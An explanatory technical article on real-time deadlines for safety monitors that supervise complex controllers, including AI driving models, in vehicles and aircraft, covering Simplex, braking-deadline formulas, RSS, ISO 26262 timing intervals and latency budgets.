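# Real-time limits on AI oversight in safety-critical systems

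## What a safety monitor does and why its time is limited

A safety monitor checks whether another component is behaving safely while a machine is operating, and can trigger a safe response if it is not. Engineers fit monitors to aircraft, medical devices and automated vehicles, usually because the component in charge is too complex for anyone to prove it correct beforehand. Someone reviewing a document or computer code can spend another hour on it if they are unsure, but a vehicle keeps moving while its monitor computes. The monitor's verdict is therefore useful only if it comes while a safe response is still possible.

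Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h and an object lies 30 m ahead. The object is unlike anything in the driving software's training data, and it might be crumpled cardboard or concrete. The software plans to drive on, and a monitor checks that plan. The monitor may be unable to tell cardboard from concrete from a single camera image, and would probably do better with more images and more computation. But at 13.9 m per second, the car reaches the object in about 2.2 seconds, and the monitor has less time than that because the car needs some of the distance to brake.

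### A capable component and a simpler supervisor

The Simplex architecture, a widely used way to supervise a controller of this kind, goes back to Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as switching between a high-performance control subsystem and a high-assurance one. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a safety controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor, called the decision module, that chooses between them.

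In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they could not verify. The system starts a timer and runs the fast program first, allowing it only to rearrange the items. If the fast program finishes in time, the system makes a quick pass through the list to check that the items are in order. If the program runs out of time or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and it comes quickly whenever the fast program works.

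Steering a vehicle is harder to check, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking the state that the command would put the vehicle in. If the safety controller could still handle that state, the decision module accepts the command without knowing how good it is. Otherwise, it rejects the command. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller, which uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, can manage.

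The decision module must therefore identify the states from which the safety controller can still keep the system within its limits indefinitely, even allowing for the machine's inertia. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these the recoverable states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time. The monitor has to switch before the car leaves the recoverable states, and slightly before it reaches their edge, because the monitor checks the car only at intervals. One common method moves the switching boundary inwards according to how fast the system's state can change and how long each interval lasts. With ten checks per second at 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 m between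 checks.

The safety guarantee therefore depends partly on timing. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller run in every control cycle, the short repeating round in which the system reads its sensors, computes and sends commands.

The fallback is the response that the monitor triggers. It can be a complete second controller, as on the 777, or one fixed manoeuvre such as braking. In a road vehicle it should lead to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that the vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip, usually a stop in a safe place. Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated driving, has an emergency stop that relies on dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own motion. According to Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software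 for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Autoware keeps copies of the necessary software on both the main computer and a redundant one, because the stop has to work when the normal functions are failing. Machines that cannot stop need a different stable state. Hobbs and colleagues give as examples a safe circling pattern for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A fallback that takes longer to carry out has to begin earlier.

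### Approving an action or interrupting it

An approving monitor must approve each command before it reaches the brakes or the steering. An interrupting monitor lets each command take effect at once, checks it in parallel, and triggers the fallback if it finds a problem.

Approval adds the monitor's latency (the time from an input arriving to the corresponding output being ready) to every command, most of which are safe. The delay a vehicle can tolerate depends on its control cycle. In the Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, a timer starts the perception software every 100 milliseconds and the control software every 30 milliseconds. A check on each control command has to finish within those 30 milliseconds or it delays the command. Designers therefore do as much of the work as they can in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from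 Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions algebraic switching conditions that engineers derive at the design stage and that cover only the next control period. Real-time reachability, a more thorough method, computes the states the machine could enter next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a basis for Simplex switching that works within the computing resources available during operation, though its overhead is a drawback on small onboard computers.

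In some machines, a monitor that must approve each command can run late with little danger. Sha mentions an infusion pump that lets patients request painkillers after surgery. The pump can refuse or postpone a dose, and the wait is unpleasant but seldom dangerous. A moving car cannot wait as safely. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) explains that when a control command arrives late, the buffer still holds the previous value and the actuator applies it. If the previous command was "hold 50 km/h" and the monitor withholds approval for a new one, the car keeps driving towards the object at 50 km/h.

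Interruption avoids the delay in normal operation, but the danger grows while the monitor computes. The monitor must act by the last safe moment, the latest time at which a given fallback still prevents the harm, and it may come close to that limit. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and within ten seconds the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that Auto GCAS projects the path of this one recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored profile of the terrain plus a buffer. The pilot's commands pass through unaltered until the two meet, when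 the system takes over.

A vehicle can use monitors in both positions. One monitor can take a fraction of a second to approve a planned lane change, while a separate one tracks the distance ahead and can brake at any time.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers of real-time systems, which must respond within a set time, classify deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. The definitions in *RTGPU* (2025) and *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) largely agree.

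A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic. A car's command to brake for an object has a hard deadline, because once the car is too close to stop, even a correct command can't prevent the collision.

A deadline is firm if a late result is worthless but does no great damage, so the system discards it. Throttle commands come close to this, since a new one soon replaces any that arrives late. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) describes a task that sends throttle commands 20 times a second and can miss at most three deadlines in 20. A fourth miss may make the vehicle late or even cause a collision. Three misses in a row would leave the throttle on an old command for an extra 150 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 2 m.

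Occasionally missing a soft deadline only lowers the quality of the service. For example, a film on the rear-seat screen stutters if frames arrive late, but the car drives just as safely.

A monitor's verdict can have a hard or a firm deadline, depending on the design around it. If the car drives on until the monitor objects, the deadline is hard. If the car instead brakes whenever no verdict has arrived by the last safe moment, a late verdict is merely useless, so the deadline is firm. The hard deadline then applies to the timer and the brake command, which are far simpler to verify than a judgement about an unfamiliar object. Sha's sorting program works this way. Its timeout default, which is what the system does when no verdict has come by the deadline, is to use the slow program.

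Some rule of this kind is hard to avoid in automated driving. Yano and Azumi argue that engineers cannot rule out rare deadline misses on the processors that driving software needs. Execution time varies with the number of objects in the scene, the density of the laser measurements, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running. A single worst-case figure covering all of this is too pessimistic to be of much use, and the longest time measured in tests, even with an added margin, can still fall short of the true worst case. They conclude that the system should detect an approaching miss while the computation is still running, and guarantee that the emergency manoeuvre then executes. A car that brakes on a timeout will sometimes brake for harmless objects such as cardboard.

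### Models that write before they act

Some components that now need supervision are closely related to chatbots. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and text and produces actions, such as a steering command or a trajectory for the next few seconds. Some VLAs write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. DriveVLM, an early driving system of this type, describes the scene, analyses it, then plans.

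Writing takes time because these models usually generate text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. The model runs its whole network to produce each token, and that token is an input to the next run, so the runs cannot happen in parallel. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, a round figure for illustration, a chain of thought of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) takes two seconds. In that time the car covers 28 of its 30 m.

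Actions can have the same problem. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that when a VLA produces its actions as tokens, the delay grows with the number of values in each action, which makes high-frequency control harder. Other VLAs produce all the values in one pass or refine them in a few steps. This shortens the action stage, but not the time the model takes to write any chain of thought beforehand.

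There is still a reason to want such a model as a monitor. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Simplex switching and similar methods work on physical quantities such as distance and speed, and are not designed to notice that a VLA has misread an instruction or reported something that is not there. A distance check can establish very quickly whether the car can still stop before the object, but not whether the car needs to stop.

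Adding another layer is not enough to fill this gap. The same researchers tested a simple monitor meant to catch a driving VLA heading in the wrong direction at junctions, on 16 routes in a simulator. The monitor never detected a conflict. When they combined it with richer text descriptions of the scene, the driving score fell because the safety layer's limits on the control commands cut short evasive manoeuvres. The test covered one deliberately naive monitor on one benchmark, but it shows that a safety layer can do harm even when it detects no conflict.

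### Better verdicts and fewer responses

More checking tends to improve a verdict. A second image can correct an error in the first, the object fills more of the picture as the car approaches, and a model with time to reason can consider that cardboard shifts in the wind. But the car has fewer ways to respond as it gets closer. At 30 m it might still slow down gently or move into a free lane. Some metres later only hard braking will stop it short of the object, and after that braking can only reduce the speed of the impact.

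The monitor could avoid the problem by relying on the distance check alone and braking for everything it cannot identify. This would replace missed hazards, where the monitor fails to trigger a needed fallback, with false alarms, where the fallback is unnecessary. Besides causing needless braking, false alarms can lead people to switch the monitor off and lose its protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

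The designers of Auto GCAS therefore made it wait. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before the latest possible start. If the recovery began at that latest start, the aircraft would just scrape the ground while pulling up. An automatic recovery that begins less than 1.5 seconds before it does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted and the lack of a reaction is evidence that something is wrong. Waiting this long leaves little margin for error in the terrain data or the predicted path.

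Other machines need a different balance. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening for no reason. The car lies between the two, since braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, while driving into concrete can kill. A correct decision must also come in time, and Li, Yin and colleagues warn that safety measures that add latency can make it ineffective. Suppose a car approaches concrete 100 times. A monitor that recognises the concrete 99 times, but only once the car is too close to stop, prevents no collisions by braking, whereas one that recognises it 80 times, in time to stop, can prevent 80.

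## Working out the deadline

For a car that can only brake, the deadline depends on how far away the obstacle is, how fast the car is going and how hard it can brake. The car uses up part of the distance while braking. It can cover the rest at its present speed before the brakes have to come on, which takes

t = (d − v²/2a) / v

Here d is the distance in metres from the front bumper to the obstacle, and v is the speed in metres per second. The deceleration, a, is the rate at which braking reduces the speed, in metres per second squared (m/s²). Hard braking at 7 m/s² slows a car by about 25 km/h every second. The term v²/2a is the braking distance, because a car that slows evenly takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed.

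At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car needs 13.8 m to stop when braking hard at 7 m/s². If the object first becomes detectable 30 m ahead, the car has 16.2 m left before it must start braking, and it covers that distance in 1.17 seconds. Only part of that time is available to the monitor, because sensing the object and applying the brakes also take time.

Now suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the object is 80 m ahead. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, to 55.1 m. That leaves 24.9 m, which the car covers in 0.90 seconds, so the available time is shorter even though the object is more than twice as far away.

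Suppose the car is again travelling at 50 km/h, 30 m from the object, and the fallback is gentle braking at 3 m/s², which passengers would hardly mind. The braking distance is then 32 m, and the formula gives about −0.15 seconds, so braking should have begun 0.15 seconds ago. A car that starts braking gently at 30 m hits the object at about 13 km/h.

Each fallback has its own deadline. At 50 km/h, the deadline for gentle braking comes 1.3 seconds before the one for hard braking, however far away the object is. A requirement such as "the monitor must respond within one second" is incomplete unless it specifies which fallback the monitor will trigger.

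### Time to collision, time to brake and time to react

Traffic researchers have several measures of how close a situation is to a crash. The best known is time to collision, the time until two road users collide if both continue as predicted, usually at their present speed and direction. For the car at 30 m it is 2.16 seconds, which is too long for a deadline because the car would then have no room to brake.

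Time to brake is the time left until the latest moment at which braking still prevents the collision. For a stationary object, it equals the available time in the formula above, which can also be written as d/v − v/2a, or the time to collision minus half the time the car needs to stop. *AuthSim* (2025), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, instead describes time to brake as the time a following car needs to slow to the leading car's speed. For a car approaching a stationary object at 50 km/h, that would be 1.98 seconds, which is far too late a deadline.

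*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, extends the idea to any manoeuvre. Its time to manoeuvre is the latest time at which a given manoeuvre, such as braking, steering or accelerating hard, still avoids the collision. Time to react is the latest of these times over a chosen set of manoeuvres.

A rough calculation shows how much later the deadline can be if the car steers instead of braking. Suppose the car has to move 2 m sideways to clear the object and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The move takes about 0.9 seconds, ignoring the time the steering takes to build up. At 50 km/h, with the object 30 m away, the swerve has to begin within 1.27 seconds, only slightly later than hard braking. At 100 km/h, with the object 80 m away, the swerve can begin as late as 1.99 seconds, compared with 0.90 for braking, because the time needed to move sideways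 does not grow with speed in this simple model. But a monitor can use the later deadline only if the next lane is free and stays free, and if the car can swerve that hard at that speed without losing control.

Reachability methods can also estimate the time to react. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) mentions earlier work that estimates it as the first time step at which the set of reachable states is empty. That method over-approximates the time to react, so its result can be later than the true deadline, and a monitor that relied on it would need an extra margin.

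Sometimes the deadline for every manoeuvre has passed. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) presents a monitor for the dilemma zone, the stretch of road in which a car is too close to an amber light to stop safely but too far away to get through before red. Latency can create such a zone. If the amber lasts three seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h can reach the line in time from up to 41.7 m away. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 46.0 m to stop, so a car between 41.7 m and 46.0 m away can neither stop before the line nor reach it in time. If it reacts in half a second, it needs only 39.1 m to stop and the dilemma zone disappears.

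### Response time in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The formula for t holds only if the object stays where it is and the car keeps a constant speed until it brakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) relaxes both conditions. It is a set of mathematical rules for safe driving that researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For one car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

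D = vρ + ½cρ² + (v + cρ)²/2a − u²/2b

or zero if this comes out negative. The response time ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the longest time the rear car may take before it starts braking. The rear car's speed is v, its greatest acceleration during the response time is c, and its deceleration afterwards is at least a. The front car travels at speed u and brakes at no more than b.

The terms describe the worst case. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time, covering vρ + ½cρ², then brakes from its higher speed. Meanwhile the front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after a distance of u²/2b. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that if the front car brakes harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so it is enough to check the distance at those two moments. A monitor can therefore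 test the rule instantly from present speeds and positions, without simulating the manoeuvre.

If a stationary object takes the place of the front car (u = 0) and the rear car does not accelerate (c = 0), solving for ρ gives the formula for t. The available time is then the longest response time that RSS permits at that distance.

Assuming that the car does not accelerate is optimistic, because the driving software that the monitor supervises may be making a mistake. If the software could accelerate the car at 2 m/s² while the monitor computes, the available time at 50 km/h and 30 m would fall from 1.17 to 0.86 seconds. To keep the full 1.17 seconds, the designer would have to prevent the software from accelerating the car until the monitor finishes its check.

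Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's comfortable braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's emergency braking. With these values, a car at 50 km/h must stay 30.5 m from a stationary object, so 30 m is slightly too close. Behind another car at the same speed, it needs a gap of only 18.4 m, because the front car takes 12 m to stop.

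The result depends heavily on how the designer assumes other cars will behave. The Mobileye paper notes that if the front car could brake infinitely hard, the rear car would have to treat it as standing still, and normal traffic could not flow. But if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof no longer holds. The paper therefore proposes that regulation set reasonable values for these assumptions. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, the RSS distance allows for both accelerating throughout the response time, according to the formal verification of the rules in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

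Pedestrians are harder to predict because they can stop or turn abruptly. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on simulated accident scenarios. Time to collision identified only about 3% of the pedestrians labelled as critical, and RSS identified 28%. The researchers' own measure, which allows for a pedestrian walking in any direction, identified 45%. The labels also allowed for changes of direction, which favours that measure. Still, a pedestrian who turns can quickly make a straight-line prediction wrong. At the fast walking pace of 2.8 m/s that the researchers assume, a pedestrian covers 3.3 m in 1.17 seconds, enough to step from the kerb into the car's path.

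The car's braking also varies. If a wet road cuts the deceleration from 7 to 4 m/s², the braking distance at 50 km/h grows to 24.1 m and the time available at 30 m shrinks to 0.42 seconds. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, write that a car can also lose braking ability while driving, because a part fails or a protective mechanism restricts it. They predict when such a mechanism will trigger and adjust the RSS values beforehand, so the car can increase its distance while it can still brake normally.

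### The fault tolerant time interval

Carmakers also set deadlines for faults inside the vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018), the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) describes this interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event.

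The system's response time has two parts. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection, as defined in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the scheme to networks of connected devices. The fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the system reaches a controlled state. Their sum must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024). *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies the same limit to the switch from the normal driving channel to its backup.

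For a monitor, the detection interval includes the time it takes to reach a verdict, and the reaction interval covers the fallback. The standard measures time from a fault, but driving software can mistake concrete for cardboard without anything having broken. Aniculaesei and Elhajji explain that a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a system's functions are insufficient. In such a case, designers can measure time from when the object becomes detectable.

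They must also decide when the hazardous event begins. If it begins at the collision, the car at 50 km/h has 2.16 seconds. But a car that brakes hard after 1.17 seconds stops at 3.15 seconds without hitting anything. Measured to standstill, its response would seem too slow, because the 2.16-second limit ignores the delay that braking adds to the car's arrival. It makes more sense to end the interval at 1.17 seconds, the last moment when full braking can still prevent the collision, and require the brakes to be working fully by then.

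Jones and colleagues note that engineers currently judge the start of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose computing a hazard score from 0 to 100 based on factors such as proximity, relative speed and road conditions. Engineers would then measure how long after a fault the score crosses a threshold, and use the shortest time for each hazard as the interval. This makes the measurement more repeatable, though someone still has to choose the threshold. Designers also largely decide how to divide the interval, since ISO 26262 calls for this but gives very little guidance on how to do it (*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, 2019).

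### Deadlines that change with speed and scene

A single fixed deadline has to suit the most urgent situation, and so wastes time in all the others. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, let the deadline change with speed. In their example it is the time the vehicle would need to travel 20 m if it accelerated at 2.5 m/s² from its present speed v:

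deadline = (−v + √(v² + 2 × 20 × 2.5)) / 2.5

A vehicle therefore travels no more than 20 m between sensing and acting, whatever its speed, which suits lorries driving in a platoon with a fixed gap. The formula has no braking term, so it does not show whether a car can still stop for an obstacle. The table compares its deadline with the time available if a car brakes hard, at 7 m/s², for an object 30 m ahead.

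| Speed | Time to collision at 30 m | Available time before hard braking | Time to travel 20 m while accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.60 s | 3.00 s | 1.87 s |
| 50 km/h | 2.16 s | 1.17 s | 1.29 s |
| 70 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.15 s | 0.97 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.08 s | none | 0.70 s |

At 70 km/h, a computer that used the 20 m rule would allow 0.97 seconds before braking, but the car has to brake within 0.15 seconds. Above about 74 km/h, the car can't stop within 30 m no matter how quickly the monitor decides.

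Yi and colleagues save energy by running the processor more slowly when the car is moving slowly and deadlines are longer. They divide the range of deadlines into modes and design each mode for its shortest deadline. Switching to a mode with a longer deadline causes no missed deadlines, but switching to one with a shorter deadline unavoidably adds a delay, so the designer has to reserve a margin for it. A monitor that adapts to speed has to switch to the shorter deadline before the car speeds up.

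The deadline depends on more than speed, because some objects matter more than others. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that estimates how much delay each camera's processing can tolerate in a given scene. For each nearby road user or object, the model starts with a long delay, usually one second, and checks whether the car could still avoid a collision by braking hard afterwards. If not, it shortens the delay by 33 milliseconds and checks again. The most urgent object in a camera's view sets the limit for that camera.

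Zhuyi uses only 90% of the distance and, unless the car is already braking harder, a deceleration of 4.9 m/s². For the car at 50 km/h, those settings reduce the available time from 1.17 to 0.53 seconds. Zhuyi also allows for the time the perception software needs to confirm an object over several images. If the software currently takes 33 milliseconds per image and needs five images to confirm the object, the formula gives a tolerable delay of roughly 0.12 seconds per image.

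The team tested Zhuyi in nine simulated scenarios with Nvidia's driving software. In one, the car ahead left the lane at speed and revealed a stationary obstacle. The front camera could tolerate a delay of only 167 milliseconds at the most urgent moments, while the side cameras could tolerate at least 500. When the team ran the software at different rates, the car needed about 6 images per second to avoid a crash in this scenario, and Zhuyi's highest estimates ranged from 6.5 to 11.7. The estimates were on the safe side in all nine scenarios. However, Zhuyi does not account for perception errors or for objects that the software has not yet detected, so it is least informative about the mistakes a monitor is meant to catch.

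### Late detection and uncertain distance

If the driving software first reports the object at 20 m instead of 30, only 0.45 seconds remain before the car must brake hard. A monitor whose timer always runs for 1.17 seconds from the first report would not account for this delay. The car would be less than 4 m from the object when the timer ran out, and would hit it at about 43 km/h despite braking hard. The monitor should calculate the last safe moment from the car's position and speed, and update it with every new measurement. At 50 km/h on a dry road, that moment comes when the car is 13.8 m from the object, however late the software detects it.

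An error in the distance has a similar effect. At 50 km/h, each extra metre in the estimate makes the calculated deadline 0.07 seconds too late. If the estimate is 10% too long, the deadline is about 0.2 seconds too late at 50 km/h and 30 m, and about 0.3 seconds too late at 100 km/h and 80 m, which is a third of the available time. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's system located traffic lights in a simulator to within 0.4 m, which would shift the deadline by only 0.03 seconds at 50 km/h, but an unfamiliar object on a real road may be much harder to locate.

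A conservative d is therefore shorter than the best estimate. The designer can start with the measured distance and subtract the largest error plausible in the current light and weather, based on test data from similar conditions. Subtracting only the average error would often leave d longer than the true distance. The designer then subtracts the gap the car should leave when it stops and, if the sensor measures from behind the windscreen, the distance from the sensor to the front bumper. With a measurement of 30 m from the bumper, a possible error of 2 m and a gap of 1 m, d is 27 m and the available time is 0.95 seconds.

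Each allowance makes the fallback start earlier and will cause some false alarms. Designers should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, for example by shortening the distance for a wet road after already reducing the assumed deceleration. The measurement may improve as the car approaches, which lets the monitor reduce the allowance for error. The monitor should accept a shorter distance at once, but wait for several consistent measurements before accepting a longer one, because a single wrong reading could postpone the deadline past the last safe moment.

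When something blocks the view, there may be no visible object to measure the distance to. In that case, d can be the distance to the nearest point where someone could emerge, in line with the common-sense rule behind RSS to be careful in areas with limited visibility. A car at 50 km/h needs 13.8 m to stop, so if a parked van 12 m ahead hides the pavement, there is no available time. A faster monitor would not help, and the car has to approach the van more slowly.

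## Dividing the time among the parts of the system

The car at 50 km/h has 1.17 seconds before it must brake hard, and the monitor can use only part of that time. A camera must first expose an image and transfer it to the computer. Perception software then finds the objects in the image, and planning software chooses a trajectory. After the monitor checks the trajectory, an arbitration step selects either that trajectory or the fallback, and the brakes or the steering carry it out.

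### From the camera to the brakes

Images are already slightly old when they reach the computer. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports that the main camera of a robot arm has a timestamp offset of 18 ms and a readout time of 33 ms, which add up to about 50 ms. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a delay of about 120 ms between an event and the arrival of its image for a remotely driven vehicle.

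Perception and planning usually take longer. In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 296 ms from the camera shutter to the planner's output on a driving computer for production cars, within a budget of 350 ms. In their earlier design, the step that combines the results of several perception programs ran once every 100 ms, so a result that just missed one round had to wait for the next. They removed this wait by starting the step as soon as the results from the same exposure had arrived.

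Large driving models are slower still. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on a full-size vehicle. One model, DriveVA, computed a plan in 1.03 seconds, but the plan was ready 1.50 seconds after the camera read the newest image. Converting images, preparing them for the model and publishing the result took the rest of the time. A designer who allowed only for the model's computing time would have left out almost a third of the delay.

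A monitor can be fast if it checks something simple. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) built one that takes about 1.1 ms to check whether a planned trajectory stays within the vehicle's limits on acceleration and turning. It does not yet check for obstacles.

Finally, the machine takes time to respond. The remotely driven vehicle took an estimated 270 ms to carry out a steering command, while the robot arm began to move after about 15 ms.

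### The monitor's half second

The table divides the 1.17 seconds among these steps. All the shares are assumed, and the last column gives measured figures from other systems for comparison. Planning has no share because the monitor checks an existing plan, and the fallback is a brake command that needs no new plan.

| Step | Assumed share | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Measured elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
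| Perception, including exposure and transfer | 0.20 s | 2.8 m | 0.30 s including planning (Saito and colleagues) |
| Communication and arbitration | 0.05 s | 0.7 m | Up to 0.10 s of waiting in a fixed cycle (Saito and colleagues) |
| Brake build-up | 0.30 s | 4.2 m | About 0.27 s, but for steering (remotely driven vehicle) |
| Margin | 0.12 s | 1.7 m | |
| Monitor | 0.50 s | 6.9 m | 0.001 s for a simple check (Moller and colleagues) |

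The monitor therefore has 0.50 seconds. If all the communication comes after its decision, the monitor receives data about the object when the car is 27.2 m away and must decide by the time the car is 20.3 m away.

The perception share is optimistic. If the car needed the full 350 ms that Saito and colleagues allowed, the monitor would have only 0.35 seconds, although their figure includes planning. The brake share is more cautious, because it is based on the car not slowing down at all for 0.30 seconds. If the braking force rises evenly over that time, the car travels only about 2 m further than with instant full braking, equivalent to a delay of 0.15 seconds. The margin covers delays that have no share of their own, such as the wait for the next image. In a system that processes an image every 100 ms, that wait alone could use up most of the margin.

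The other steps take 0.67 seconds in total, even when less time is available. At 100 km/h with the object 80 m ahead, the car has 0.90 seconds, which leaves 0.23 seconds for the monitor. On a wet road at 50 km/h with the object 30 m ahead, the car has only 0.42 seconds, so even a monitor that decided instantly would be too late.

### Worst-case execution time and tail latency

Dividing the time only helps if each step finishes within its share. The worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given computer, with any input and in any hardware state. If engineers know this time for every step, and how long each step may have to wait for the processor, they can guarantee that the system will meet its deadline.

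Even for a neural network running alone, the largest input may not be the worst case. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*, examined an object detector called SSD, which resizes every image to the same dimensions and so does the same amount of arithmetic each time. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, accepts images of different sizes, and its resizing method makes some small images need more arithmetic than larger ones.

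When tasks share a graphics processor (GPU), the time each one takes is much harder to bound. The tasks slow each other down, which *PairSight* (2026) attributes to competition for the GPU's cache and memory. This competition continues even when each task has its own processing units. The amount of slowdown depends on which operations happen to run at the same time, so a reliable bound would have to cover every combination. Liu and colleagues add that GPU work cannot be interrupted once it has started, so an urgent task may have to wait for a less urgent one.

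Laboratory measurements do not solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues ran five driving models on the vehicle, using the same type of GPU as in the laboratory, the computing times of three models differed from the laboratory results by more than 10%. Saito and colleagues measured their production computer in controlled scenarios and give no strict upper bound. They warn that the variation could grow with more objects and lanes to process.

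Yano and Azumi argue that even when engineers can calculate a bound, it may be too pessimistic to be of much use. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues note in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that industry often relies instead on measurements plus a rule-of-thumb buffer, such as 50%, without knowing the real safety limit.

Without a usable bound, designers have to look at tail latency, the latency of the slowest small share of cases, which an average can hide. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a network that has to produce a result every 100 ms. When other work used a quarter of the processor's capacity, the network took 33 ms on average, but the slowest 1 in 100 results took at least 111 ms, so the device missed its limit about every ten seconds.

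Unusually slow responses can come from parts of the system other than the neural network. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a small model car typically took 60 ms from capturing an image to applying a command, and the neural network took only 2.5 ms of that. The slowest of 528 images took 308 ms. A full-size car at 50 km/h would travel about 3.5 m in the extra time.

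The production computer's latencies varied much less, with a standard deviation of 15 ms, so its 350 ms budget is 3.6 standard deviations above the average. If the latencies followed a bell curve, about 1 in 6,000 would exceed the budget, or about one every ten minutes at ten plans a second. Computing times often have a longer tail than a bell curve, so the true rate could be higher.

### Requirements that allow some misses

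A weakly-hard requirement allows a system to miss at most m deadlines in any k consecutive cycles.

Suppose a fast check gives a verdict every 100 ms, and the requirement allows at most two misses in any ten cycles. If both misses come in a row, 300 ms pass between verdicts, and the car travels 4.2 m at 50 km/h. A requirement of at most one miss in any five cycles allows the same share of misses, 20%, but never two in a row, so the longest gap is 200 ms and the car travels 2.8 m. For a monitor, the longest gap usually matters more than the share of misses, because an object can come into view just after a verdict. The designer has to subtract the extra wait from the monitor's allowance, which means subtracting 0.2 seconds under the first requirement and 0.1 seconds under the second.

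Papers differ in what m counts. Xu and colleagues use it for the number of deadlines a task meets, so they would write the first requirement as at least eight deadlines met out of ten. They also describe a simpler rule that limits only the number of consecutive misses.

A missed deadline can be harmless on a straight, empty road but dangerous during an emergency manoeuvre. Busy scenes also give the perception software more to process, so misses may cluster when they are most dangerous. A weakly-hard requirement therefore suits checks that repeat many times before the system has to act, but not the last check before it is too late to act safely, because no later cycle can make up for missing that one.

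### Supervising latency during operation

If engineers cannot rule out late results, the system has to detect them while driving. *Online latency monitoring of time-sensitive event chains in safety-critical applications* (Peeck, Schlatow and Ernst, 2021) presents a way to do this for part of the Autoware driving software. In that part, programs on two separate computers combine data from two laser scanners, classify the points, detect objects and plan a trajectory.

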